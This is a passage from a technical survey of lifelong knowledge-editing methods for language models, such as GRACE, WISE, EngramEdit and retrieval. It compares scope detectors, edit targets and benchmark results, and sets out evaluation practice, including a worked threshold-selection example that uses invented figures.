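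Because different wordings contain different sequences, the model first writes four rewordings of each edited statement. EngramEdit then trains one shared change to the looked-up information at the last token of the subject's name, such that all five wordings lead to the new answer. Finally, it divides this change among the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end there. For a batch of edits, it solves

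$$\min_U \; \lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

The matrix $A$ records which wording contains which sequence, and $B$ holds the desired changes. Each row $u_j$ of $U$ is the update for one sequence. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common sequences because they are more likely to appear in unrelated text.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model favoured the new answer over the old one on 97.0 per cent of unseen rephrasings. On neighbouring prompts, it favoured the original answer 85.2 per cent of the time, down from 86.8 per cent. These scores use CounterFact's lenient scoring rule. Without the four rewordings, the score on unseen rephrasings was 75.0 per cent.

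Sequence length works much like GRACE's radius. When Cai and colleagues edited only two-token sequences, generalisation was 96.4 per cent, and 84.5 per cent of neighbouring prompts kept their original answers. Four-token sequences alone gave 57.8 and 87.4 per cent. Adding single tokens to the usual lengths reduced the share of neighbouring prompts that kept their answers from 85.2 to 74.6 per cent, without improving results on rephrasings.

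An exact trigger makes it easy to trace when an update fails to activate or activates on the wrong prompt. Only 1.95 per cent of the rephrasings contained none of the sequences updated for their own fact, but these accounted for half of the failures on rephrasings. On the neighbouring prompts, 567 of 17,534 initially correct preferences became wrong. In 92.24 per cent of these regressions, as the paper calls them, the prompt activated at least one update, usually one made for a different fact.

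Showing that updates caused these errors also requires the error rate for prompts that activated none, because updates might be active on most prompts anyway. That rate was only 0.28 per cent. Together with the 44 errors behind it, it implies that only about one prompt in ten activated an update, and that between a quarter and a third of those went wrong. The overall error rate is therefore low because neighbouring prompts rarely contain an edited sequence. A user who asks about subjects with similar names could see many more errors.

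### How the detectors age

In WISE, the matrix that stores the edits also determines the routing score, so each new edit can change how the router treats earlier ones. *DKME* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) attributes much of the forgetting in such editors to this coupling, particularly when a stream of edits covers many subject areas or repeatedly changes facts about one subject. DKME first learns a separate space where a query's position depends on the fact it concerns. It then clusters the edits in that space and stores each cluster in its own part of the memory. Adding an edit should then not change how the others are located.

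*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps WISE's routing score but checks the results after each round of editing. It tests its side memories on a pool of examples and calculates each memory's error rate. If a memory fails too often, REPAIR deletes it and trains a new one on the failed examples. The check can find only errors that the examples cover, so an operator would have to include rephrasings to detect misses. The published procedure returns only the failed examples to training, so deleting a memory would also lose the edits that had worked unless the software restores them in some other way.

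EngramEdit stores updates for exact sequences, so edits interfere only when they share a sequence. After 5,000 edits, 8.7 per cent of the facts shared a sequence with another fact, but these accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed when queried in their original wording.

The table compares the designs by how they detect scope. MELO belongs here because a query that matches one of its clusters activates an adapter, although the clusters work much like GRACE's keys.

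| Editor | What the detector compares | What it learns from | When it rejects a query | What a match delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Texts of the query and each edit | Example edits with queries in and out of scope | Best probability is below 0.5 | An answer from a second model |
| WISE, REPAIR | Outputs of the original and edited matrices | The edits, with irrelevant queries | Score is not above the threshold | The edited matrix's output |
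| MELO | Hidden state and cluster centres | No training | Query lies outside the nearest cluster | An adapter for frozen weights |
| RECIPE | Query and stored edits | Example edits | Similarity is below a learned threshold | Extra prompt vectors |
| MEMOIR | Patterns of large activations | No training | Overlap is below a fixed threshold | Output from selected columns, added to the original |
| LightEdit | Texts of the query and five retrieved facts | 1,000 labelled examples | No fact reaches a probability of 0.5 | Facts in the prompt, old answer suppressed |
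| EngramEdit | Exact token sequences | No detector training; edits use generated rewordings | No updated sequence appears | Changed table vectors |

Detectors also have to keep working when an operator replaces the model. SERAC's classifier takes only text as input, and Mitchell and colleagues used the same trained editor on T5 models of several sizes with nearly identical results. WISE and MEMOIR depend on the activations of one layer, so the operator has to make every edit again for the new model.

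## What a correct match does not deliver

GRACE and HoReN train each stored vector to produce one answer. This works for rephrasings, but other questions also depend on the edited fact and need different answers. Even with a perfect scope detector, these methods could only insert the stored vector or leave the old computation in place, and for some questions both give a wrong answer.

When a correctly matched query still gets a wrong answer, the fault lies in the replacement vector. In the earlier formula for paraphrase generalisation, perfect matching sets $a$ to 1, so the score equals $s$, the share of matched queries that get the right answer. Most published scores don't separate missed queries from unsuitable vectors, because both give the user a wrong answer.

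### A different question about the same fact

Suppose an edit makes the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". The stored vector would also make the model answer "Keir Starmer" to "What office does Keir Starmer hold?", which reverses the same fact, and to "Is Boris Johnson the Prime Minister?", which needs a yes or no.

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tests reverse questions using findings from cancer research. Each update compares two treatments. In one example, the drug combination FULV is inferior to another, IFL, for colon cancer. The edited question asks how FULV compares with IFL, and the model must answer "superior", "inferior" or "no difference". The reverse question swaps the treatments, so the right answer becomes "superior". Other questions ask the model to compare the treatments in its own words, or to recommend a treatment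 when the question names neither option.

The researchers made 283 updates in weekly batches to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B. O-LoRA fine-tunes adapters on each batch, and the last row shows how the unedited model does when the prompt includes the relevant fact.

| Method | Edited question | Rephrased | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
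|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +59.4 | +1.8 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| WISE | +14.0 | +4.3 | −2.5 | −4.6 | +0.6 |
| MEMOIR | +57.7 | +51.5 | +13.7 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| O-LoRA | +65.4 | +50.9 | +30.6 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Fact in the prompt | +65.0 | +59.6 | +19.7 | +21.5 | +49.2 |

GRACE gained almost nothing even on rephrasings, so its low scores mostly reflect missed matches. But better matching would have helped little on the reversed questions. About 43 per cent of MedKIT's updates have the answer "no difference", which stays the same when the treatments are swapped. A perfect detector with GRACE's stored vectors would therefore get about 43 per cent of reversed questions right, and the models already averaged 40 per cent before any edits. A vector trained to produce the word "inferior" can't help with a question that asks for a recommendation, because the answer should list drugs and doses.

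MEMOIR recognised most rephrasings, but its gain on reversed questions was only about a quarter of its gain on rephrasings. The scores don't show whether it failed to recognise the reversed questions or answered them as if they were the original questions.

Editors with an added memory did much less damage to other knowledge than weight editors. GRACE changed scores on neighbouring cancer facts by at most 1.1 points on any model, while AlphaEdit lowered them by 20 to 53 points. But MEMOIR was less stable on its own edits. Its gain on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 46.5 points for new updates to 14.4 for earlier ones. The memory editors were also no better than fine-tuned adapters at helping models use new facts more widely. On reversed questions, the adapters gained 19 points on average across models, compared with 14 for MEMOIR and less than 1 for GRACE.

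### Consequences of an edit

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits each behaviour in isolation. In their example, an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. When asked for the second-latest pandemic, the model should then answer "swine flu", but it still gives its old answer. If a detector treated this question as in scope, the stored vector would make the model answer "COVID", which is also wrong.

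An operator could add a separate edit for the second-latest pandemic. This works for consequences that someone anticipates, but each one needs its own entry, and every added key increases the chance of a misfire.

Medical images raise a related problem, because a correction may hold only for a time. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark of 16,276 questions and tested four editors on six models that read images and text. In one task, they correct an answer about a patient's earlier scan and then ask about a follow-up scan. If the disease has progressed, the corrected answer may no longer be true, even though the question and much of the image are the same.

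This task was among the hardest for all four editors. However, its score counts only the errors that an edit introduces on the later scan. An editor that never applied its edits would get a perfect score, so a good score means little unless the edit also works on similar cases.

### Questions that combine edited facts

MQuAKE-Remastered is a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. One of its edits moves the origin of jazz to Indonesia, and the test question is "In which country was the music genre played by Hamid Drake created?" Drake plays jazz, so the answer should now be Indonesia. A stored vector can succeed here because the edited fact is the last step, so its answer is also the final answer. It would fail if the edited fact came first. For example, after the Starmer edit, the vector would produce a name in response to "Where was the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom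 born?" when the answer should be a birthplace.

Choosing the right entry also becomes harder when a question depends on two edited facts. Suppose one edit makes Drake a samba player, another moves the origin of samba to Indonesia, and a user asks which country Drake's type of music comes from. The entry about Drake leads to "samba", which is not a country. The entry about samba leads to Indonesia, but the question never mentions samba, so the detector could find that entry only by first applying the other edit. An application could avoid this by splitting the question in two and using the first answer to write the second query.

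Jung, Son and Lim (2026) tested GRACE on this benchmark in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. With GRACE, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 6.0 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.9 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about single edited facts, both models scored only about 1 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, because one of the options was the old answer, which an unedited model tends to choose. With GLIME, the paper's own method, which changes the model's weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 18.4 per cent on the multi-step questions and 63.3 per cent on the multiple-choice ones.

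We can learn little about GRACE's edit targets from its results, because it seems to have applied almost none of them. When LLaMA-3.1-8B with GRACE wrote its own answers, it gave the new answer for only 3.5 per cent of the edited facts themselves. Jung and colleagues wrote the edits as unfinished statements but tested them as questions in a chat format, which could easily prevent a match. On rephrasings, under a more lenient scoring rule that supplies the correct preceding tokens, GRACE scored 0.203, compared with 0.201 for the unedited model.

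MedKIT's additional test on WikiBigEdit is more informative because some of the editors did recognise rephrasings. Averaged over two models, MEMOIR gained 38.1 points on rephrased questions but lost 0.8 on multi-step ones. MEMIT, which edits the weights directly, gained 22.8 points on rephrased questions and nothing on multi-step ones. Models edited without stored vectors can therefore also use edited facts poorly in longer reasoning, and replacing the vector with a more flexible target may not be enough to fix this.

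In the medical image benchmark, combining means correcting the model on a scan with a single finding, then asking about that finding on a scan that also shows others. Even BalancEdit, a GRACE-like editor that did best overall on most models, rarely transferred the correction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to matching. The models' hidden states point in very similar directions, and editors such as GRACE act only within a small region around each key, so they miss scans with several findings.

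### Answers of several sentences

A single vector may also be too small to carry a long answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with up to 600 corrections from the biographies in GRACE's original experiments, leaving out the longest ones. Before editing, the model's perplexity on the correct text was 27.4.

| Edits | GRACE: perplexity | WISE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 1.91 |
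| 10 | 8.67 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 9.67 | 1.14 |
| 600 | 9.34 | 3.12 |

A perplexity of 9.34 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 11 per cent. WISE's 3.12 corresponds to about 32 per cent. Neither probability is high enough to expect the model to write the whole passage correctly unaided.

The test reuses the edited prompts, so each query should match its own key exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRACE does worse because it trains so few numbers for each answer (4,096 in this model). Two other results fit this explanation. HoReN gets modest scores on whole-passage answers, even for the original questions, and MELO gets much lower perplexity with adapters.

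Vector size doesn't easily explain why GRACE did much worse after ten edits than after one, since each vector is the same size in both cases. After a single edit, GRACE was nearly as good as WISE on LLaMA-2-7B and equally good on Mistral-7B (1.39 against 1.40). Corrections from the same biography may have had such similar keys that GRACE applied the wrong one. The single-edit test may instead have used text that was easier for GRACE, although WISE did better with ten edits than with one. Logging which entry GRACE applied to each prompt would show whether matching played a part.

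The Temporal test gives clearer evidence about the target. The editor receives the opening of a Wikipedia article on a recent subject and trains the model to continue it with a paragraph written by GPT-4. The test then uses the same opening to measure how well the model predicts the article's real continuation. In an example about self-driving cars, the training paragraph mentions advanced sensors in general, while the real article lists radar, lidar and thermographic cameras. Because the prompt doesn't change, matching should not be an obstacle.

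After 75 edits to GPT-J-6B, GRACE reached the required prediction quality on 28 per cent of the real continuations and WISE on 37 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the unedited model. Both did well on the training paragraphs, scoring 0.97 and 0.96 respectively. GRACE had evidently stored those paragraphs, but this helped it less with a different text on the same subject. However, the sample is small, and the two editors differ by only about seven texts.

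### Telling a failed match from a failed target

An engineer can tell the two failures apart by inserting the right vector by hand, however far the query is from the key. If the answer is then correct, the detector caused the failure. If it is still wrong, better matching can't help, as with the errors that remained in WISE even with perfect routing.

A second check puts the edited fact in the unedited model's prompt to see whether the model can then answer the question.

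| Normal run | Right vector inserted by hand | Fact in the prompt | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Matching |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Edit target |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model's use of the fact |

In MedKIT, stating the fact in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 65.0 points on the edited questions but by only 19.7 on the reversed ones. Some of the errors on reversed questions therefore come from the model's difficulty reversing a comparison, and a new edit target wouldn't necessarily remove them.

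### When a local correction is enough

Sometimes an operator wants to correct only one answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues offer GRACE for quick fixes between larger rounds of retraining. If a customer service model gives the wrong telephone number or answers a particular question with an insult, few other answers depend on the correction. A narrow edit is useful here because its effects are easy to predict and undo. In MedKIT's tests of general abilities, GRACE caused average losses of 2 to 4 per cent, while AlphaEdit's losses ranged from 53 to 82 per cent.

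This defence is much weaker for a fact that supports other decisions. A medical model might correctly say that one treatment is inferior and then recommend it to the next patient. Thede and colleagues list correct recall without correct use among the failures that matter most in practice, and point out that closed questions alone can't detect it. An operator who checked only the edited question would think the problem was solved.

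### Putting the edited fact in the prompt

For longer outputs, PENME (Rizwan and colleagues) avoids the fixed target by putting the retrieved fact in the prompt and having the model write its response from that. A match then gives the model information instead of a finished answer, so the model can use the same edit differently for each question.

The last row of the MedKIT table suggests how much putting the fact in the prompt could help if matching were perfect. Llama-3.1-8B gained 21.5 points on open comparisons and 49.2 on recommendations, where every editor gained little or nothing. Part of the gain on recommendations may come from naming the two treatments, which the original request leaves out. LightEdit's good results on RIPE's questions about related facts also support this approach.

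Results depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the fact. A one-line statement of the fact raised Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's score by 60.8 points on the edited questions but lowered it by 4.7 points on reversed questions. The abstract of the original study raised the score by 24.2 points on the edited questions and 21.7 points on reversed questions.

The detector still has to find the fact. IKE, another method in the MedKIT comparison, puts examples based on past edits in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gained 50.3 points on the edited questions but lost 1.0 on rephrasings. Requests for a recommendation are even harder because they don't name the treatments. A keyword search placed the right study among its top three results for 40 per cent of the edited questions, but for none of the recommendation requests.

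To help with such requests, a detector would have to retrieve facts that might affect the answer, not just those the question restates. This would also add more irrelevant facts to the prompt, which could harm locality, as it did when LightEdit ran without its cross-encoder.

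## Choosing a method and testing the edited model

An operator can store corrections in a codebook, write them into the model's weights, or keep them as text and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Several experiments compare two or more of these options on the same edits.

### Codebooks and weight editors on the same edits

Fang and colleagues tested several editors on LLaMA-3.1-8B with the same stream of zsRE edits. Two of them, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, change the feed-forward weights. AlphaEdit computes a weight change, then removes the part that would alter the layer's output for a sample of Wikipedia text. UltraEdit computes each change in one step from a hidden state and a gradient, and rescales it using running statistics from earlier edits. Each mean in the table is the arithmetic mean of the paper's three scores.

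| Edits | Editor | Reliability | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | WISE | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | UltraEdit | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | GRACE | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
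| 10,000 | WISE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | UltraEdit | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

HoReN's geometric mean was 0.97 after 2,000 edits and 0.96 after 10,000. AlphaEdit did best of the four editors in the table at 2,000 edits, but by 5,000 its locality had fallen to 0.03 and its reliability to 0.18. Fang and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit fixes its protected sample before the first edit, so the sample can't cover later edits. This explains the lost edits. Locality must have fallen for another reason, such as gaps in the original sample, because the unrelated questions used to measure it concern things the model knew from the start.

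The collapse may come after fewer or more edits on other models. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.74 on LLaMA-3.1-8B but 0.95 on the larger SEA-LION. Fang and colleagues tested the weight editors beyond 1,000 edits only on LLaMA-3.1-8B, because testing them on the other models would have taken too long.

### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Whether GRACE or WISE ranks higher depends on which average is used. After 10,000 edits, WISE leads by 0.51 to 0.38 on the geometric mean, and GRACE leads by 0.68 to 0.57 on the arithmetic mean. In the arithmetic mean, GRACE's perfect locality makes up for nearly all its missed rephrasings.

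The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so a small change in a score near zero can shift it a lot. On LLaMA-3-8B, GRACE's paraphrase generalisation was 0.01 after 100 edits and 0.02 after 500, and this difference of 0.01 raised its overall score from 0.21 to 0.27. A difference that small could come from questions to which the unedited model already gave the requested answer.

The arithmetic mean gives too high a score to an editor that does nothing. An unedited model averages at least 0.33 because its locality is perfect. AlphaEdit averaged 0.13 after 10,000 edits, so the model would have scored higher with no edits.

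Both averages rank UltraEdit above GRACE and WISE at 10,000 edits, even though 58 per cent of the tokens compared in its answers to unrelated questions had changed. Few operators would accept that in exchange for better answers to edited questions. It is safer to set a minimum for each measure and compare only the editors that meet it. A minimum locality of 0.95 excludes both weight editors at both sizes, leaving GRACE, WISE and HoReN.

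### Newer weight editors

GLIME, a weight editor by Jung and colleagues, trains on each new edit together with a few earlier ones. It also trains on pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts, to preserve the model's general behaviour. Finally, it removes from each update the directions that earlier updates relied on. In a test with 5,000 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit's scores dropped sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's stayed much steadier.

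When LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote its own answers on MQuAKE-Remastered, GLIME gave the new answer to 80 per cent of rephrasings, against 51 per cent for AlphaEdit and 5 per cent for GRACE. GLIME's locality was 0.379. GRACE's was 0.714, which is probably close to the unedited model's score because GRACE applied almost none of its edits in this test. GLIME therefore seems to have lost about half of the answers it should have kept.

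Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, question the practice of changing the same layers for every edit. Their editor uses two networks that they train beforehand. The first reads the gradients of an edit and selects the layers to change, and the second computes the changes. The first network's reward is

$$r_{\text{select}} = r(\text{selected layers}) - r(\text{all layers})$$

where $r$ is higher when the new answer is more probable, recent edits survive and unrelated outputs stay the same. The reward is positive only if changing some of the layers works better than changing them all. HiEdit improved on RLEdit, an earlier editor of the same type, by an average of 8.48 per cent while changing half as many layers per edit. With 20,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods began to lose both general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000.

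Weight changes can also be reversible. A 4-bit model stores each weight as a rounded code, and many nearby values round to the same code. *In-Cell Learning* keeps each updated weight within the range that rounds to its original code, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. The update is a separate file that an operator can subtract. On several published models, this method stored 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts. The updated model still behaves differently from the released one. After six sequential updates, its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was 13.7 points lower. Subtracting the file also removes all its facts at once, so it can't replace deleting a single codebook entry.

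### Retrieving the correction into the prompt

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval with editing on a much larger scale. They built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs, from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, and used it to update five models in eight batches. For retrieval, they stored each pair as text, used a sentence encoder to find the two stored questions most similar to the user's query, and added both pairs to the prompt.

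ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model. With retrieval, the models correctly answered nearly all the edited questions over the whole sequence, and 78.64 per cent of rephrasings. They answered 66.16 per cent correctly when a language model had reworded the questions in the voice of a character, such as a detective or a pirate. Retrieval at most doubled the time per query.

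Thede and colleagues found the result on rephrasings somewhat surprising, because GRACE also retrieves stored edits and generalises poorly, though they did not run GRACE themselves. One likely reason for the difference is that the retrieval system's sentence encoder is trained to place paraphrases close together. Another is that the system has no radius and always supplies two facts, which the model can ignore if they are irrelevant. A codebook could use the same kind of encoder, as INLAY does, so part of retrieval's advantage doesn't depend on storing text.

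Retrieval also has trouble matching queries to edits. As the store grew, accuracy on rephrasings of older edits fell because the search had more entries to choose from and only two fit in the prompt. Accuracy on questions that combined two edited facts improved little. The search found both facts in only about 10 per cent of cases, since such questions never name the link between them.

In the MedKIT tests on cancer research, Thede and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. On Llama-3.1-8B, keyword retrieval gained 10.8 points on the edited questions, far less than GRACE's 59.4, and retrieval with a sentence encoder trained on biomedical text gained nothing. Neither method helped on rephrased questions. Both methods searched abstracts of cancer studies, including all those from before 2025, whereas the WikiBigEdit system searched short question-answer pairs. Removing the older abstracts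 made the search find the right study much more often.

Putting the right abstract directly in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on edited questions by 29.5 points, less than half the gain from a one-line statement of the finding. An operator should therefore store the correction, with a link to its source, rather than the abstract.

Search errors don't explain everything in MedKIT. The keyword search ranked the right abstract in its top three for 40 per cent of the edited questions and 49 per cent of the rephrasings. If a retrieved abstract helped as much as one supplied by hand, the expected gains would be

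$$0.40 \times 29.5 \approx 11.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.49 \times 20.1 \approx 9.8$$

points. The first is close to the measured 10.8, but the measured change on rephrasings was −0.5. The paper blames the search's sensitivity to wording, which these recall figures don't support. MedKIT's poor result for retrieval on rephrasings therefore needs another explanation before it can count against the approach in general.

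### What each option requires

| Option | Access | Needed before the first edit | Storage on LLaMA-3.1-8B | Removing one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, HoReN | Hidden states, gradients and the serving code | A radius or similarity threshold | About 4,100 numbers per edit, plus the key | Delete its entry |
| AlphaEdit | Weights and gradients | Statistics from 100,000 text samples | 293.6 million changed weights in total | Restore the old weights and repeat the other edits |
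| HiEdit | Weights and gradients | Example edits and unrelated queries for training | Changes to the selected layers | Restore the old weights and repeat the other edits |
| Retrieval | The prompt | A search method | Text and search data for each edit | Delete its record |

PENME and A-GRACE also need rephrasings and lookalike prompts for training. For some weight editors, the operator or another model has to mark which words of a query name its subject.

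The serving software can matter more than any of this. In MedKIT's tests, GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR needed custom code that vLLM, a fast program for running language models, doesn't support. Generating all the test answers for one update took roughly 100 to 500 seconds with these editors, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for most methods that could use vLLM. Better integration with vLLM might close much of the gap, but someone would have to write and maintain it.

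Retrieval is the only one of these options available when the operator can reach the model only through a commercial interface. It is also the better choice when a correction should affect recommendations or explanations.

Hidden-state replacement suits an operator who controls the serving code and has many narrow corrections with short answers, especially if individual edits must be easy to remove. GRACE may be enough when the questions an application sends are always worded the same way. If users write their own questions, the operator needs a better detector, such as HoReN's. Weight editing makes more sense for a few hundred lasting corrections on standard serving software, provided the edits preserve locality in the model being edited.

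### Scoring the answers a model writes by itself

Many published scores come from teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each new one. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" but the model would start with a different first name. The test replaces the wrong name with "Horacio", so the model can still earn credit for "Coppola", even though a user would see only the wrong name.

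The gap between a model's teacher-forced score and its chance of writing a fully correct answer grows with the length of the answer. If the model predicts each token correctly with probability $p$ when all the earlier ones are right, its expected teacher-forced score is $p$, but its chance of writing all $L$ tokens correctly is $p^L$. With $p = 0.9$ and five tokens, these values are 0.90 and 0.59.

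*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scoring inflates results. The conventional test used teacher forcing, cut each output to the length of the right answer and gave credit for partial matches. The realistic test put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped naturally and used another language model to judge the answer. The table shows scores on zsRE after single edits to Llama-3-8B.

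| Editor | Edited question, conventional | Edited question, realistic | Rephrasing, conventional | Rephrasing, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.995 | 0.698 |
| ROME (revised version) | 0.996 | 0.820 | 0.971 | 0.789 |
| MEMIT | 0.982 | 0.803 | 0.961 | 0.781 |
| GRACE | 0.999 | 0.036 | 0.261 | 0.032 |
| WISE | 0.859 | 0.091 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

GRACE and WISE lost far more than the others, even on the edited questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to models that gave the right answer and then continued with false information. Cutting the output to the length of the right answer hides these errors.

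The added instruction alone was probably enough to cause GRACE's drop. When the researchers added it but kept the rest of the conventional scoring, GRACE's reliability fell from 0.998 to 0.412, while the other editors each lost less than 0.1. GRACE's 0.412 is close to its conventional score on rephrasings in the researchers' own dataset (0.366), so most of the remaining credit could come from the unedited model. The instruction must have moved the hidden states too far from their keys. An operator should therefore create and test edits with the exact instructions and chat format the deployed model will receive.

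HoReN's published scores come from free generation, but the test cuts each answer to the length of the target. A reliability of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that anything the model wrote after that point was correct.

Switching from teacher forcing to free generation can raise a score, because the matching rule may change too. In the GLIME tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the switch raised AlphaEdit's score on MQuAKE rephrasings from 0.497 to 0.514, but lowered its score on the edited prompts from 0.912 to 0.604. Results from the two kinds of test shouldn't appear in one ranking.

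### A test procedure

The first step is to run the unedited model on every test query, in the format used in deployment, and save its answers as a baseline. The edited model should then answer the same queries with the same decoding settings. Sampling should be off in both runs so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect of editing.

The final test should use different rephrasings from those used to train a projector or set a threshold, preferably by different writers. The threshold should also be tested on edits that weren't used to choose it. The style of rephrasing can make a large difference. On WikiBigEdit, scores were 12 points lower for rephrasings in a character's voice than for plain ones.

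Three kinds of out-of-scope query are useful: ordinary traffic, queries that resemble an edited one but change the subject, and queries that keep the subject but ask about something else. The results for each kind should stay separate, because lookalikes are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set built to include them. Tests of general abilities are also useful out-of-scope checks. In the GLIME paper, GRACE left the model's scores on five such tests unchanged after the full sequence of edits, while WISE's score for following instructions fell from 0.532 to 0.209, even though both methods freeze the original weights.

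If a language model judges the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions. For MedKIT, two clinicians scored 100 responses. The judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' average at 0.83 on treatment comparisons, but only 0.64 on open recommendations.

The tests should be repeated as edits accumulate, for example after 100, 1,000 and the full number expected in use. MedKIT added two earlier updates to a fixed-size pool after each weekly batch and retested the pool after every second batch. This takes little enough compute to do routinely and can reveal forgetting long before a full test would. A codebook also needs to be tested on the complete set of unrelated queries each time, because any new entry can misfire.

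For every query, the log should record the best-matching entry, its distance or similarity, whether the edit applied, and the final answer. The operator can then count misses, misfires and bad targets (where the right edit applied but the answer was wrong) separately. Weight editors have no such log, so the operator can only test them by comparing answers.

### Choosing a threshold from the results

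The following example uses invented results for a codebook that accepts matches above a chosen cosine similarity. The test has 1,000 rephrasings and 10,000 unrelated queries from ordinary traffic.

| Threshold | Rephrasings: no edit | Rephrasings: wrong edit | Rephrasings: right edit, wrong answer | Unrelated queries that trigger an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 300 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
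| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 250 |

At a threshold of 0.85, 170 of the 1,000 rephrasings fail if every miss counts as a wrong answer, an in-scope error rate of 17.0 per cent. This comprises 12 per cent misses, 2 per cent misfires and 3 per cent bad targets. The misfire rate on unrelated queries is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. At the other two thresholds, the in-scope error rates are 32.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the misfire rates on unrelated queries are 0.02 and 2.5 per cent.

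Let $\pi$ be the share of real traffic that falls in the scope of some edit. The overall error rate is

$$E = \pi\, e_{\text{in}} + (1 - \pi)\, e_{\text{out}}$$

where $e_{\text{in}}$ is the in-scope error rate and $e_{\text{out}}$ the misfire rate on unrelated queries. For a million queries, this gives the following number of errors.

| Share of traffic in scope | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 |
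|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 525 | 4,166 | 25,100 |
| 10 per cent | 32,680 | 20,600 | 35,000 |
| 50 per cent | 162,600 | 87,000 | 75,000 |

A benchmark with equal numbers of rephrasings and unrelated queries, as in the last row, favours a threshold of 0.80. If only one query in a thousand concerns an edit, 0.80 causes about 48 times as many errors as 0.90.

Setting the error rates of two thresholds equal shows where the best choice changes. For 0.90 and 0.85,

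$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.0040 - 0.0002}{0.325 - 0.170} \approx 0.0245$$

so 0.90 is better while less than about 2.4 per cent of traffic is in scope. The same calculation puts the change from 0.85 to 0.80 at about 32 per cent. If a misfire on an unrelated query does five times as much harm as an in-scope error, the right-hand side becomes five times as large, and 0.90 remains the better choice up to about 11 per cent.

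The operator can estimate $\pi$ from the share of live queries that trigger an edit. At a threshold of 0.85, 88 per cent of rephrasings trigger some edit, rightly or wrongly. If 0.5 per cent of all live queries do, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.005 - 0.004}{0.88 - 0.004} \approx 0.0011$$

or about 0.11 per cent. Roughly four in five of the applied edits would then be misfires on unrelated queries, and the operator should raise the threshold to 0.90. This estimate is sensitive to sampling error. With 40 misfires in 10,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.54 per cent, which would put $\pi$ between zero and 0.24 per cent. The whole range still favours 0.90, but if it had included the change at 2.4 per cent, the operator would need more unrelated queries, or a hand-labelled sample of live traffic, before choosing.
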